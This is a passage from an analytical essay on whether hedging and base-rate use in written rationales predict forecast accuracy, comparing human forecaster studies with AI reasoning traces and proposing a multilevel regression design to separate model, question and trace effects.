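This affects how to read the human studies, because a correlation across single forecasts is not the same as a within-person correlation. The forecast-level results of Karvetski, Huang and colleagues pool forecasts from thousands of people, so they partly reflect who wrote each rationale. Among these studies, only Zong and colleagues report a within-person result on hedging, for company analysts. That result and their weaker one across analysts show the same pattern as the invented example.

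One model's traces resemble one person's answers, so the exam results are most naturally compared with human results within individuals, which go in the same direction. Repeated traces on one question are a purer case than psychologists can usually get, because the model answers each time with no memory of its earlier attempts.

### A similar split in AI reasoning

Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, found a related pattern in four small open-weight models. They gave the models the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages, from English to Yoruba, which has far less text for models to learn from. They replaced one word in a model's reasoning with its opposite and measured how much the probability of its original answer fell. A large drop means the answer depended on the written reasoning.

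Models relied more on their reasoning in languages where they were less confident. Within a language, though, their less confident answers depended on the reasoning no more than their other answers did. Someone who knew only the average for each language might wrongly expect any low-confidence answer to depend heavily on its reasoning.

On questions that mainly required knowledge, the changed word affected 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. Resck and colleagues suggest that models use their reasoning when they can't recall the answer, which happens more often in languages they handle less well.

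The comparison across languages has only eight data points, however many questions lie behind each one. Only 35% of outputs were usable in Yoruba, compared with 97% in English, so the Yoruba results may come from an unusual selection of answers. Here the relation disappeared within languages rather than reversing, but the language averages would still mislead someone judging a single answer.

### When caution improves a forecast

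Hedging can also change sign because its value depends on the forecaster's usual mistake. A forecaster who writes more cautiously will often give a probability closer to 50%. If a type of event happens with probability p and the forecaster says f, the expected Brier score is:

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster can change only the second term. If an overconfident forecaster says 90% for events that happen 75% of the time, moving to 80% cuts that term from 0.0225 to 0.0025. If an underconfident forecaster says 75% for events that happen 92% of the time, moving to 65% raises it from 0.0289 to 0.0729. Caution therefore helps where overconfidence is common, but hurts where forecasters are already underconfident.

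Tetlock's experts were overconfident, so it makes sense that the ones who said "maybe" did better. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, found underconfidence instead in 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts in a Canadian government intelligence unit. The forecasts were very good, with 94% on the correct side of 50%, but the probabilities were too close to 50%.

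Mandel and Barnes showed this by stretching each forecast away from 50%:

New forecast = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

With a = 2.2, a forecast of 75% becomes 92%. The adjustment reduced the typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. They chose 2.2 because it worked best on these same forecasts, so the gain on new ones would probably be smaller. They advise other organisations to check their own records before copying the adjustment.

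That study used numerical probabilities. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), translated 2,013 forecasts with phrases such as "likely" into numbers and found that these were also too cautious on average. Analysts like these would have been better calibrated if they had used stronger words.

The analysts were still excellent forecasters despite their caution. Mandel and Barnes point out that people are underconfident when they can tell likely events from unlikely ones better than they think they can. Comparing this unit with Tetlock's experts would therefore link caution with accuracy, even though more caution would have made the unit's own forecasts worse.

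The same reasoning applies to AI forecasters. Doubt that moves a model's probabilities towards 50% should help if they are too extreme, but not if they are already too close to 50%. Further training can change a model's calibration, so a result for one version may not hold for the next.

### What else shapes people's words

Mandel and Barnes also found more underconfidence in forecasts that were harder or more important to policymakers. The result for harder forecasts is surprising, because people are usually more overconfident on harder problems. They attribute this to accountability. Intelligence analysts must defend their judgments to managers and sceptical readers, whereas Tetlock's experts knew that researchers would analyse their forecasts anonymously and in bulk.

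This is plausible, but Mandel and Barnes did not compare analysts under different degrees of accountability. Managers also reviewed the forecasts, and colleagues often contributed to them, so some of the caution may have come from the review rather than from the analyst who wrote the first draft.

Status might also matter if junior staff hedge to protect themselves. In this unit, senior analysts were better than junior analysts at separating events that happened from events that didn't (AUROC 0.951 against 0.909), but they were no less underconfident. This is some evidence against a large effect of status, at least where managers check everyone's work.

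Education and effort also differ between people, and effort probably explains much of the link between long rationales and season-long accuracy in ACE.

Differences between people in schooling, rank or fear of a manager can't explain differences between traces that one model produces with the same settings. Any part of the human correlation that comes from those personal differences will therefore be absent within the model. The traces still vary because the questions differ and because attempts differ by chance.

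### The house styles of models

Comparing different models may be less like comparing people than it seems. A model's style comes from its training text and later tuning, and developers can change how much a model hedges without changing the information it contains.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two training methods that have opposite effects on hedging. Many developers tune models with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of a human judge. Reward models tend to give confident wording higher scores, which pushes a model to drop its hedges regardless of its confidence. Training a model to reason at length makes it express uncertainty more often. Two models could therefore differ greatly in hedging because their developers used different methods.

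A confident style can also go with wrong answers. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid human persuaders argue for assigned answers to quiz questions. When the assigned answer was wrong, quiz takers followed Claude 46% of the time and the human persuaders 35% of the time. When it was right, the figures were 89% and 85%. An analysis of the wording suggested that Claude was more persuasive because it expressed more conviction. The researchers had instructed Claude to persuade, so this isn't its ordinary style, but it shows that a simple instruction can lead a model to write confidently in support of a wrong answer.

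The same habit can relate to accuracy differently in different models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's answers to a set of mathematics problems by length. For DeepSeek-R1 and a model trained on its output, unusually long traces were a sign of failure. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the longest tenth of traces were still right 84.4% of the time, only a few points below its best tenth. Its long traces contained a lot of repeated checking that neither advanced the solution nor introduced errors.

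Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, measured how much of each reasoning trace was spent checking, restating or undoing earlier work. Most of their ten models were less accurate when this share was higher. In mathematics, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was instead more accurate when the share was higher, even among its answers to the same question. A reader who had learned from the other models to distrust traces full of checking would have misjudged Claude's mathematics traces.

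### Features that should help any forecaster

Some findings about human forecasters may still apply to models, because some features of a rationale are closely tied to the task rather than to the forecaster's psychology. If a type of event happens 15% of the time and little else is known, a forecast near 15% will do well on average, whether it comes from a professor, a beginner or an AI model.

Feng and colleagues' results give this argument some indirect support. Besides length and checking, they had another model map each trace as a graph of steps, marking the ones that belonged to abandoned attempts. They then calculated the failed-step fraction:

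Failed-step fraction = steps in abandoned attempts / all steps

The fraction is the share of a trace's steps that belong to approaches the model later gave up, so six such steps out of 20 give 0.3. In all ten models, including Claude, correct answers tended to have a lower fraction in both mathematics and science. Picking the answer with the lowest fraction from 64 generated for each problem raised accuracy on a mathematics competition by up to 10%.

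So a measure of how the attempt was going kept the same direction across models, but the amount of checking did not. These results don't cover forecasting, where abandoning a line of argument may be a sensible response to new evidence. The model that drew the graphs could also often detect wrong final answers. Feng and colleagues say the labels do not depend on this ability, but it could have influenced them.

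Citing a base rate can improve a forecast only if the rate is relevant and the forecaster uses it. The rate at which sitting presidents win re-election does not help predict a race in which no sitting president is running. Even a relevant rate does not help if it appears in the trace but does not affect the forecast.

The clearest evidence against the idea that base rates help whoever uses them would be that, across many questions, one model's forecasts are no better when it uses a relevant base rate than when it doesn't. Further evidence would be that using base rates goes with accuracy only when researchers compare different people or different models, since better forecasters may cite base rates for other reasons.

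An experiment that increased the use of base rates without improving accuracy would also be evidence against it. Probability training in ACE had roughly this result among the newcomers that Karvetski, Huang and colleagues analysed. But with 413 people, the comparison had less than an 80% chance of detecting a benefit smaller than about 0.28 standard deviations, so the result makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one.

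A simple correlation could also hide a real benefit. Suppose a model cites base rates mostly when it has no recent news. Those forecasts would be worse than its others because the questions are harder, even if citing a base rate improved every one of them.

### A test that separates the levels

To settle the matter, researchers would need many traces on each question from several models. They could then divide a trace's hedging into three parts. Suppose 16% of the sentences in a trace contain a hedge. The model's traces on that question average 10%, and its traces on all questions average 8%. The trace is 6 points above the model's usual level for the question, the question is 2 points above the model's overall level, and the overall level is 8%. A regression can give each part its own weight:

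Accuracy = constant + A × model's average + B × (question average − model's average) + C × (trace − question average)

A shows whether models that hedge more are more accurate. B shows whether a model does worse on the questions that make it hedge. C shows whether a trace that hedges more than usual for that model and question is better or worse. Someone comparing several attempts at one question needs C. Someone with a single trace can use B and C together, but only after seeing how that model normally writes.

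Researchers should estimate B and C separately for each model, because averaging across models would have hidden the reversal in Claude. They should also expect A to be the least certain of the three, because with ten models a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be unlikely to arise by chance, no matter how many traces each model writes.

Feng and colleagues came close to this design. They had each of ten models generate 16 traces per question on 300 mathematics and 198 science questions. They subtracted each question's average from both the measure and the accuracy, which isolates C. They left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, because those can't show which traces are better. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) similarly found that trace length mattered mainly on questions a model solved only some of the time.

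A forecasting version would use several hundred questions about future events, with the forecasts hidden from the scorers. The scorers would count hedges and record whether each trace used a relevant base rate. They should judge relevance without knowing the outcome. The researchers should also measure whether each model is overconfident on such questions.

The arguments above imply that C for hedging should be positive in overconfident models, where doubt makes extreme forecasts more moderate, and close to zero or negative in underconfident ones. C for relevant base rates should be positive in nearly all models, whatever their style. If it were close to zero in most models, with margins of error small enough to rule out a useful benefit, even the most promising signal from human forecasters would be little help in judging which of a model's forecasts to trust.
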